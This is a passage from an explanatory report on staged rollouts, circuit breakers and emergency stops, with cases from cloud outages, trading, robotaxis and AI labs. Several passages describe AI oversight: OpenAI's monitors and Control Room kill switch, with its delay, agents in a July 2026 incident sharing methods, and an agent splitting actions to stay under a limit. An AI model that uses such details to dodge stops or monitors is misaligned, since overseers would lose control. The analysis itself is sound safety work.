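3. During the wait, automatic health checks compare the canary group with robots on the old version. They might count crashes, collisions, late deliveries and flat batteries.
4. If the two groups look alike, the company widens the release to 500 robots, then 2,500, then all of them, with another wait and another check each time.
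5. If the robots with the new version do worse, the company stops widening the release and rolls them back to the old version.

The company only has to notice that the new version does worse, not understand why.

### How much a small group can reveal

Suppose a fault makes each robot fail at random, on average *r* times per hour of operation. If *n* robots run for *t* hours, the company should expect *rnt* failures. The chance that one robot gets through a very short time *dt* without failing is 1 − *r dt*. Multiplying these chances together for all the robots and all the hours gives e^(−rnt), the chance of no failures at all. The chance that the group has at least one failure is therefore

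P = 1 − e^(−rnt).

If the fault occurs on average once in 10,000 machine-hours, a company that watches 100 robots for 24 hours has only a 21% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 machine-hours, in which the fault would occur three times on average. The company could watch 100 robots for twelve and a half days, or 1,250 robots for one day.

Widening the release adds machine-hours quickly. With one day at each stage, the chances for the same fault are:

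| Robots with the new version | Total machine-hours by the end of the day | Chance that the fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | 21% |
| 500 | 14,400 | 76% |
| 2,500 | 74,400 | 99.9% |

The company would probably notice the fault before it reached more than 500 robots, one in twenty of the fleet. If it updated the whole fleet at once, it could expect 24 failures on the first day.

A first day without failures is only weak evidence that a rollout is safe. After 2,400 machine-hours without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one per 800 machine-hours. At that rate, the full fleet would have 300 failures a day.

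The formula also gives only the chance that the fault occurs, and someone still has to notice it. Suppose robots on the old version break down once in 1,000 machine-hours, and the new fault adds one similar breakdown in 10,000. In 400,000 machine-hours, the company would expect 400 ordinary breakdowns and 40 extra ones. The ordinary number typically varies by about 20 through chance, so the increase only begins to stand out after around that many hours. A fault that resembles ordinary breakdowns can therefore take more than ten times as many machine-hours to detect as the formula suggests.

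A staged rollout can find a fault only after it happens in the canary group. That is acceptable if the fault only makes a robot stop on the pavement, but not if a single failure could kill many people. A global stop would not prevent that first failure either.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

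The company also trained in stages after the July 2026 incident. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, its most capable line of models. It restarted the large run on August 28. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its precautions work.

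### Faults that a canary group misses

Some faults cannot occur in a canary group, however closely the company watches. If a fault occurs only on a certain date, like the one that froze the Zune music players, *r* is zero until then, and so is the chance of seeing a failure. The same is true of a flaw that does nothing until an attacker exploits it.

Other faults appear only under full load. Suppose the new software makes each robot request ten times as much map data as before. Updating 100 of the 10,000 robots raises the load on the map server by only 9%, which it can probably handle, but updating all of them raises the load to ten times what it was.

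Faults that appear only when updated machines meet are even harder to catch. The canary group is 1% of the fleet but contains only 4,950 of the fleet's roughly 50 million possible pairs of robots. If robots meet at random, the group has about one ten-thousandth as many chances as the full fleet to show such a fault.

A mistake that spreads between copies can also die out in a small rollout but keep spreading in a larger one. Suppose payment agents with a new update can mislead one another, while agents on the old version ignore the mistake. If every agent had the update, each faulty agent would mislead an average of 20 others before someone corrected it. With the update on 1% of agents, that average would fall to 0.2, so the mistake would die out. Above 5%, the average would exceed one, and the mistake could keep spreading.

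A company that went from 1% straight to 50% would therefore get no warning, while one that went from 1% to 6% would see an outbreak grow slowly enough to study. In the July 2026 incident, agents also shared methods on a message board, which tests of a single agent would not have revealed.

### Google's data skipped the stages

Companies often release new programs in stages but send settings and other data everywhere at once. CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file this way. A change sent the same way caused Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, which disrupted dozens of cloud products as well as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Meet.

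Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reposts Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On May 29, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. Google didn't find the fault during the rollout because the faulty code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy, and it received none in that period.

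At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a quota policy with blank fields entered Google's system. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds so that every region applies the same limits. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google had an off switch, which it called a red button, for the new check. Engineers were working on the outage within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The switch was ready at about 25 minutes, and Google had finished applying it by 40.

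Recovery took much longer in some regions. As the copies of Service Control restarted, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. The usual remedy is to make each copy wait a random time before trying again, and to lengthen the wait after each failure, but Google had not built this in. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some traffic to other databases.

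According to Google's report, full recovery in us-central1, one of its largest regions, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to an earlier summary from Google (2025), the outage lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49, and every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48. By either account, the service stayed down in some places long after the off switch had taken effect.

Google thinks another precaution, a feature flag, would have prevented the outage. This setting lets a company install new code everywhere but turn on the feature one region at a time, starting with its own internal projects. Google had not put one on the new check. It has since promised to require flags for changes to critical programs and to spread global data in steps, with time to detect problems.

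The outage also took down the systems Google uses to inform customers, so its first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A firm cannot make a local stop in time if the failure also disables the systems that would warn it.

### Cloudflare's three hours

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block automated visitors, or bots. Its bot filter relies on a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its entire network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database that supplies this file. This change filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally needed about 60 entries and could hold at most 200, so it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit.

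Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The file was bad only when it came from a part of the database that already had the change, so at first the network kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.

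An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Staff were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped producing and sending it at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had deployed an older version that restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Because staff took about two hours to identify the file as the cause, a perfect off switch for it could have saved at most 53 minutes of the first three hours.

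Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors because the filter kept running. But it gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots may have turned away large numbers of people. A health check that counts only crashes would miss this kind of failure. It would also miss payment agents that pay every bill twice without crashing.

Cloudflare said it would build more "global kill switches for features", which turn off one function everywhere and leave the rest of the network running. But such a switch also changes every machine at once. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare tried to turn off an internal testing tool this way and triggered an unnoticed fault in the older software. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of its web traffic.

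### Knight Capital's missing server

During a staged rollout, some machines run the new version while others run the old one. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after failing to finish such a rollout.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated Knight and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1, 2012. From July 27, it installed new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule that required a check.

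The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares without testing whether Power Peg could still stop. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

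When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the signal activated Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The staged rollout did not reveal the problem because the new kind of order did not arrive until the program began. That morning, between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

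Knight then made the failure worse with a rollback. While the faulty server was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders activated Power Peg on those as well. The old version had been safe only while no orders contained the signal that activated Power Peg, and customers' orders now did. A company that returns an AI agent to an earlier version could have a similar problem if it has since changed the agent's tools or instructions.

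Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### Choosing what trips a breaker

A circuit breaker could have limited Knight's losses. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the staff watching it had to know the limits already.

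By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic halt for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

A circuit breaker can stop a failure without identifying its cause, but its designers have to choose a quantity to monitor that the failure will change. Knight could have compared the number of orders entering its system with the number leaving it. A few hundred went in and millions came out, a clear sign of trouble whatever the cause.

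Choosing a circuit breaker's limit is harder when the failure looks like normal business. Suppose a firm that usually pays $10,000 an hour blocks its payment agent above $30,000. An agent that pays every bill twice spends about $20,000 an hour and never trips the breaker. A $15,000 limit would catch the fault, but it would also halt payments in any busy hour. A rule against paying the same invoice twice would catch it immediately, if someone had anticipated that mistake. The SEC's rule requires brokers to have both kinds of control, one for orders above a set total and one for orders that look like duplicates.

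### How market halts work

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in one day. Under current rules, trading in all US stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The halts give people time to check the news, raise money and decide whether shares have become cheap enough to buy.

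Trading programs may need much less time. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, futures contracts on the S&P 500 fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. High-speed trading firms were passing contracts back and forth, and few other buyers remained. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main contract for five seconds when the next batch of automatic sell orders threatened to push the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price soon began to recover.

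The five-second pause is good evidence that a very short halt can interrupt a feedback loop between machines. But it applied only to the futures contract, and many individual stocks kept falling. Traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some for a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9%, and the lowest limit at the time was 10%.

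Regulators responded by adding halts for individual stocks. On August 24, 2015, a sharp fall at the opening triggered nearly 1,300 of these halts. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value these funds while some of the shares were not trading. Each halt followed its own rule, but together they made prices less reliable.

As the pandemic spread in 2020, the market-wide breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. On March 16, the index hit that limit almost as soon as the market opened and ended the day down 12%. On March 18, it recovered part of its loss and closed down about 5%. None of the falls reached the next limit, 13%, but this does not prove that the halts prevented it. Traders were reacting to real news, which a 15-minute pause could not change.

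### Whether halts speed up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index hit both limits. On January 7, it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. After the pause, the loss reached 7% in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

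The design may have encouraged people to sell. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to hurry. In the US system, the first two limits are six points apart, and the second causes only another short pause.

Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 theoretical paper that a breaker can make traders act sooner as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a newer model. In both models, traders rush because they know where the limit is and fear being unable to trade.

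The measurements are less clear. The Taiwan stock exchange limited how far a share's price could move in a day. In 2003, D. Daniel Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues reported that prices there accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded that the trading halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm, but the exchanges run the breakers and so were partly judging their own rules.

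China's experience is also inconclusive. Investors were worried about a falling currency and about a ban on sales by large shareholders that was due to end on January 8, so shares might have fallen steeply even without a circuit breaker. But the speed of the second fall on January 7 suggests that badly spaced limits can make selling worse.

If firms expected a limit to trigger a halt to all payment agents, they might tell their agents to pay everything at once before it began, though a faulty agent would not hurry for that reason on its own. A capable agent that knew the limit might also split its actions into pieces small enough to stay below it. Keeping the limit secret would reduce both risks, but a halt could then catch honest users unprepared.

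### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 for training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools. The procedure combines automatic detection with a human decision. Automatic detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

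OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas in June OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. AI monitors can miss real problems and raise false alarms, so their users need to plan for both.

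A pause is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss from letting a real problem continue and *C* is the cost of the pause. If a pause wastes $10,000 of computer time and a break-in would cost $10 million, a pause is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is real. Pausing at that rate of real alarms would be harder to justify at a company that uses agents to run a vital service, because a false alarm there could cost far more.

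The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

If everyone meets the targets, up to an hour can pass between the first worrying sign and the decision to pause. This is much faster than OpenAI's response on July 19. But at the rate agents first joined their main message board that month, their number would still almost quadruple in an hour.

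In a September 2 letter, OpenAI told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, with no person making the decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI did not give the two members the logs of the July incident, and Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

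On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes how it works. Each research job has an identity number, which it must send with every request to a model. The computer running the model checks the number with Control Room and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI's monitoring systems can also stop a job, depending on how serious the problem looks.

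A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take full effect because the computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of asking Control Room about every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. People may take much longer than that to decide to give it. The rest of a stopped job may keep running, although it can get no more output from the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how many false alarms have stopped a job.

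According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. Google made the opposite choice for Service Control after its outage and promised that requests would go through if a check failed. Each choice suits its setting, because Google risks letting some customers exceed their quotas, while OpenAI risks losing some research time.

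## When stopping causes harm of its own

A robot or a car, unlike a research job, has weight and speed, and it may be holding a load or carrying a passenger when it is ordered to stop. Other people may also depend on it for work that cannot wait.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power that drives the moving parts:

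- **Category 0:** The power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or drops until a brake or the ground stops it.
- **Category 1:** The machine comes to a halt under control, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** The machine comes to a halt under control, and the power stays on.

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a fault could set a machine moving again while its motors have power. For some machines, however, losing power is more dangerous than keeping it.

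| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes lock the joints, but a magnetic gripper may drop its load | The arm slows down, then the brakes lock | The motors hold the arm still |
| Walking robot | It falls | It kneels or sits, then switches off | It stands and keeps balancing |
| Car in traffic | It coasts and may lose its power steering | It brakes or pulls over, then switches off | It halts with its lights, steering and radio link working |

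An industrial arm's joints usually lock when the power fails, because springs press the brakes shut and an electric current is needed to hold them open. If the arm has pinned someone against a wall, however, the locked joints keep that person pinned, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

A walking robot needs power to stay upright. If one tipped over stiffly, like a rod 1.7 metres long, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone. Kneeling first avoids the fall, but the motors, sensors and balancing software have to keep working for a few more seconds, and the fault may be in one of them. A category 2 stop relies on all three for as long as the robot stands.

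The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. A separate standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft that year. Companies were already using humanoid robots in warehouses, but no international standard specific to humanoids defined what an emergency stop should do.

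The three categories also don't specify where a machine should halt, which matters little for a machine bolted to a factory floor but a great deal for a car. Designers of driverless cars call the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the industry's standard definitions should set minimum requirements for this state. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, which a human driver would not do, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, the level at which a car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

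### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Its largest fleet, in Wuhan, has more than 1,000 driverless cars (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of them stopped in the middle of the road. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

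At least 100 robotaxis stalled, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some waited nearly two hours.

Passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered his calls. After about 30 minutes, the car played a recording that attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took almost two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other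 vehicles had hit the backs of some stalled cars.

The authorities have given no cause beyond the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On April 2, a city transport official said the investigation's results would be made public. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought that either a communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms could have triggered a "safe stop". They added that its designers may not have considered how traffic would be affected if many cars stopped at once.

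If Zhu is right, losing the connection had the same effect as a kill switch, although nobody had ordered a stop. The same could happen with any system that halts machines when they lose contact with a central server, including the proposed AI chips that would need a regulator to keep renewing their licences.

A new Chinese safety standard addresses the problem. Its drafters finished the text on June 16 and submitted it for approval, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). The standard lets cars use remote help but not depend on it for driving. A car that loses its connection must respond using its own systems, for example by making a safe stop. This would prevent some accidental stalls, but it would also mean that an authority could not halt a fleet safely just by cutting its connection. The authority would need to send a command the cars recognise and can carry out safely.

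Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on April 1. Later that month, the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Companies, including those whose cars had not stalled, could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities. Bloomberg based its report on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

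Some cities gradually began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In early August, people in parts of Wuhan's outer districts could book Baidu's cars again. On October 26, the carmaker XPeng announced a permit to run demonstration robotaxis throughout Guangzhou, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). Because nobody has published the cause, outsiders cannot tell whether other companies' cars have the same weakness.

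### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Three months before the Wuhan outage, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reported that some of Waymo's several hundred robotaxis in the city stopped at dark traffic lights or in the middle of junctions.

According to Waymo, which Smith quotes, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" to make sure it has chosen the safest action. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies, which added to the congestion.

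An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can leave cars stopped in the street. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each needs a check after every 40 minutes of driving, and staff can answer 40 requests a minute. Only 20 requests arrive each minute, so the cars hardly wait. In a blackout, each car might need a check after every 10 minutes of driving, so 80 requests a minute would arrive at first. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until only 400 cars are moving and sending 40 requests a minute, which is all the staff can answer. The other 400 are stopped in the road, and each waits about ten minutes.

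In general, if *N* cars each drive for *T* minutes between requests and staff answer *c* requests a minute, about *N* − *cT* cars are waiting whenever demand exceeds what the staff can handle. Doubling the staff in the example would remove most of the queue, but three-quarters of the larger staff would be idle on a normal day.

The real situation was harder to clear because some robotaxis blocked others. Smith points out that the company might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

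Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon. It said most active trips were completed before the cars returned to depots or pulled over.

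Koopman was therefore recommending that the operator halt its whole fleet earlier, but by getting the cars off the road instead of stopping them in it. The American order grounding the 737 MAX similarly let aircraft in the air continue to their next landing.

Waymo said it would update its software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the stalled cars had also created work for the city. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management chief, told a hearing in March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance", as quoted in Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

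For a single car, stopping to ask for help is often sensible. But every car in the fleet follows the same rule, so one event can make hundreds of them stop at once, and the precaution can itself become a shared flaw.

### A parked train that needed its engine

Shutting down a machine that has already stopped moving can also make it dangerous. On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying crude oil in 72 tank cars on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that the train needed them on at least 17. The locomotives' air brakes supplied the rest of the force needed to hold it, and the compressor that kept up their air pressure ran off the one engine he had left on.

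At about 11:40 p.m., someone reported a fire on that locomotive. Firefighters shut the engine down, put out the fire and left after talking to the railway. With the compressor off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, spilling about six million litres of oil. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

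The running engine was helping to hold the train in place, but nobody at the scene realised this. The train looked safe because it was standing still. Shutting down a burning engine was reasonable, and the shutdown was only one of 18 causes and contributing factors that the safety board identified. If the engineer had set enough hand brakes, the train would have stayed put without the engine.

People who order a global stop of AI agents could unknowingly cause harm at thousands of sites at once. For example, an agent that controls the temperature of a vaccine cold store might do nothing visible for hours, but if someone halts it, the vaccines may spoil overnight unless a simple thermostat takes over.

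### Why restarting takes longer

When a service shuts down, the people who rely on it may be unable to work or even to repair it. On October 4, 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. This also disabled many of the tools that engineers normally used to fix such problems. The company had to send people to the data centres, where tight security slowed them.

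Facebook's engineers then had to bring the services back gradually. Power use in individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered the electrical equipment.

Work also piles up during a halt. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud centres in Virginia made an important database unreachable. During the outage, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost track of many of them. Engineers had restored access to the database by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the system then tried to re-register so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers could not launch new virtual machines normally until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the database was back. Google Cloud's recovery in June 2025 was slow for a similar reason.

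AI agents could have the same difficulty. After an eight-hour halt, the payment agent with the $30,000 hourly limit would have $80,000 of bills waiting. If it paid them all in its first hour back, it would trip the breaker and stop again. If ten thousand agents restarted together, the banks would also receive a surge of payments.

Restarting can take even longer when someone has to prove it is safe. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 after the government's order of June 12. The model did not return worldwide until July 1. According to Perez, Anthropic first trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government, and then restored access in stages. In Wuhan, the cars stopped in one evening and returned after four months.

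Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and bills, and found that none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what must be preserved, or when the system may restart. Without such rules, officials may hesitate to order a stop because they don't know how it would end.

### When a stop is worth its cost

The rule for OpenAI's pauses also applies to stops that can do harm themselves. A stop is worthwhile when

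p × L > S,

where *p* is again the chance that the alarm is true, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent and *S* the cost of stopping. The break-even point, above which a stop is worthwhile, is *p* = *S*/*L*.

*L* includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent. If half the damage has already happened, or the stop reaches only half the faulty copies, *L* is smaller and the alarm has to be more reliable. *S* includes any accidents the halt causes and the work people lose until the service is back. If people lose work worth *c* for each hour without the service, the halt lasts *h* hours and the restart takes *r* hours, the total loss of work is *c* × (*h* + *r*). Even a false alarm that someone clears up in minutes can cause a large loss if the restart is slow.

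The rule can also help to choose between ways of stopping. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an operator suspects a dangerous fault in its robotaxis:

| Action | Loss prevented if the fault is real (L) | Cost of stopping (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars pull over at the next safe place | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Cars stop immediately in their lanes | $10 million | $2 million |

Pulling the cars over is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Stopping them immediately in their lanes would cost another $1.8 million and, if the fault is real, prevent another $6 million of harm, so it is better than pulling over only if the chance is above 30%. If an operator's cars can only stop in their lanes, stopping them is worthwhile only above 20%. A safer way to stop therefore lets operators act earlier, on weaker evidence.

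A company deciding whether to stop its systems should consider the harm to everyone, but it may consider only its own losses. San Francisco's responders had to move Waymo's cars. On August 18, Baidu's service updated its terms to list network failures and power faults among the risks riders accept when they book, according to FintecDaily. A company that doesn't pay for blocked roads has less reason to build a car that can get out of the way.

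### How dependence changes the answer

Dependence raises *S* over time. Suppose the ten thousand firms' payment agents may be paying every bill twice, and a stop would prevent $50 million in losses. Again, the figures are illustrative:

| Years of use | What firms can do without the agents | Cost per hour (all firms) | Hours until service returns | S | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experienced staff pay bills by hand | $250,000 | 8 | $2 million | 4% |
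| 3 | A few staff remember how | $1 million | 10 | $10 million | 20% |
| 6 | Nobody can pay them | $2.5 million | 16 | $40 million | 80% |

An alarm with a one-in-ten chance of being true justifies a stop in the first year, but not by the third. If *S* rose above $50 million, even an alarm known to be true would not justify halting every agent, though the fault would be no less harmful. It might be better to block only the duplicate payments and leave the agents running.

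The break-even point rises when each firm becomes less able to manage without its agent. If firms also let their agents handle larger payments, *L* grows too, and the break-even point rises more slowly or falls. Growth in the number of firms using agents doesn't raise it by itself, because if that number doubles, *L* and *S* may both double, and their ratio stays the same.

A global stop may also do more harm than the same number of separate local stops. One firm whose agent is down can hire a temporary bookkeeper or ask its bank for help. If all ten thousand firms need help on the same morning, there will not be enough bookkeepers. Stopping the agents one after another would do less harm, but those still running would keep paying twice.

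The suspension in Wuhan suggests that people can quickly come to miss a service they don't depend on for anything vital. By June, residents were asking online when the robotaxis would return. A ten-kilometre ride had cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi, according to 王. But ordinary taxis were still running, and some drivers said the roads flowed better without the robotaxis. The suspension would have harmed the city far more if the robotaxis had already driven the taxis out of business.

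Practising shutdowns regularly can keep *S* low. If the ten thousand firms switched off their agents for one morning every six months, they would have to keep someone who could pay bills by hand, and they would find out how long a restart takes. ControlAI's proposed five-minute shutdowns would cost less, but they are too short to test whether staff can pay bills by hand or how long a restart takes.

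## Whether one stop could reach every system

Suppose the developer of the payment agents decides to halt all ten thousand. Nine thousand run on the developer's own servers, and it can stop those within seconds. Another nine hundred run on machines that firms rent from cloud providers, and the developer would need the providers' help to stop them. Firms downloaded the last hundred and run them in their own offices. If the developer knows which firms these are, it can phone them and ask them to shut the agents down.

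### Where a stop can act

An agent or robot depends on several things, and removing any one of them may halt it. The times below are approximate.

| Place | Who holds the stop | How quickly it works | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer | Seconds to hours | Copies on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Credentials | The business or service that issued them | Seconds to about an hour | The agent itself, and any access it has through other credentials |
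| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes | Copies with other providers or on private machines |
| Data centre and its power | Data centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips | Nobody today, a licensing authority in some proposals | Probably days | Chips made without the control |
| Networks | Network operators | Minutes to a day | Anything that needs no connection |
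| The device | Whoever is standing next to it | Seconds | Every other device |

An agent can keep its access after its password is cancelled. Many online services give an agent a temporary pass when it logs in, so they don't have to check the password at every request. Some services keep accepting the pass until it expires, often about an hour later. OpenAI's Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a research job for a similar reason. Passes that expire sooner would make a stop faster, but every service would then depend more on the computer that issues them.

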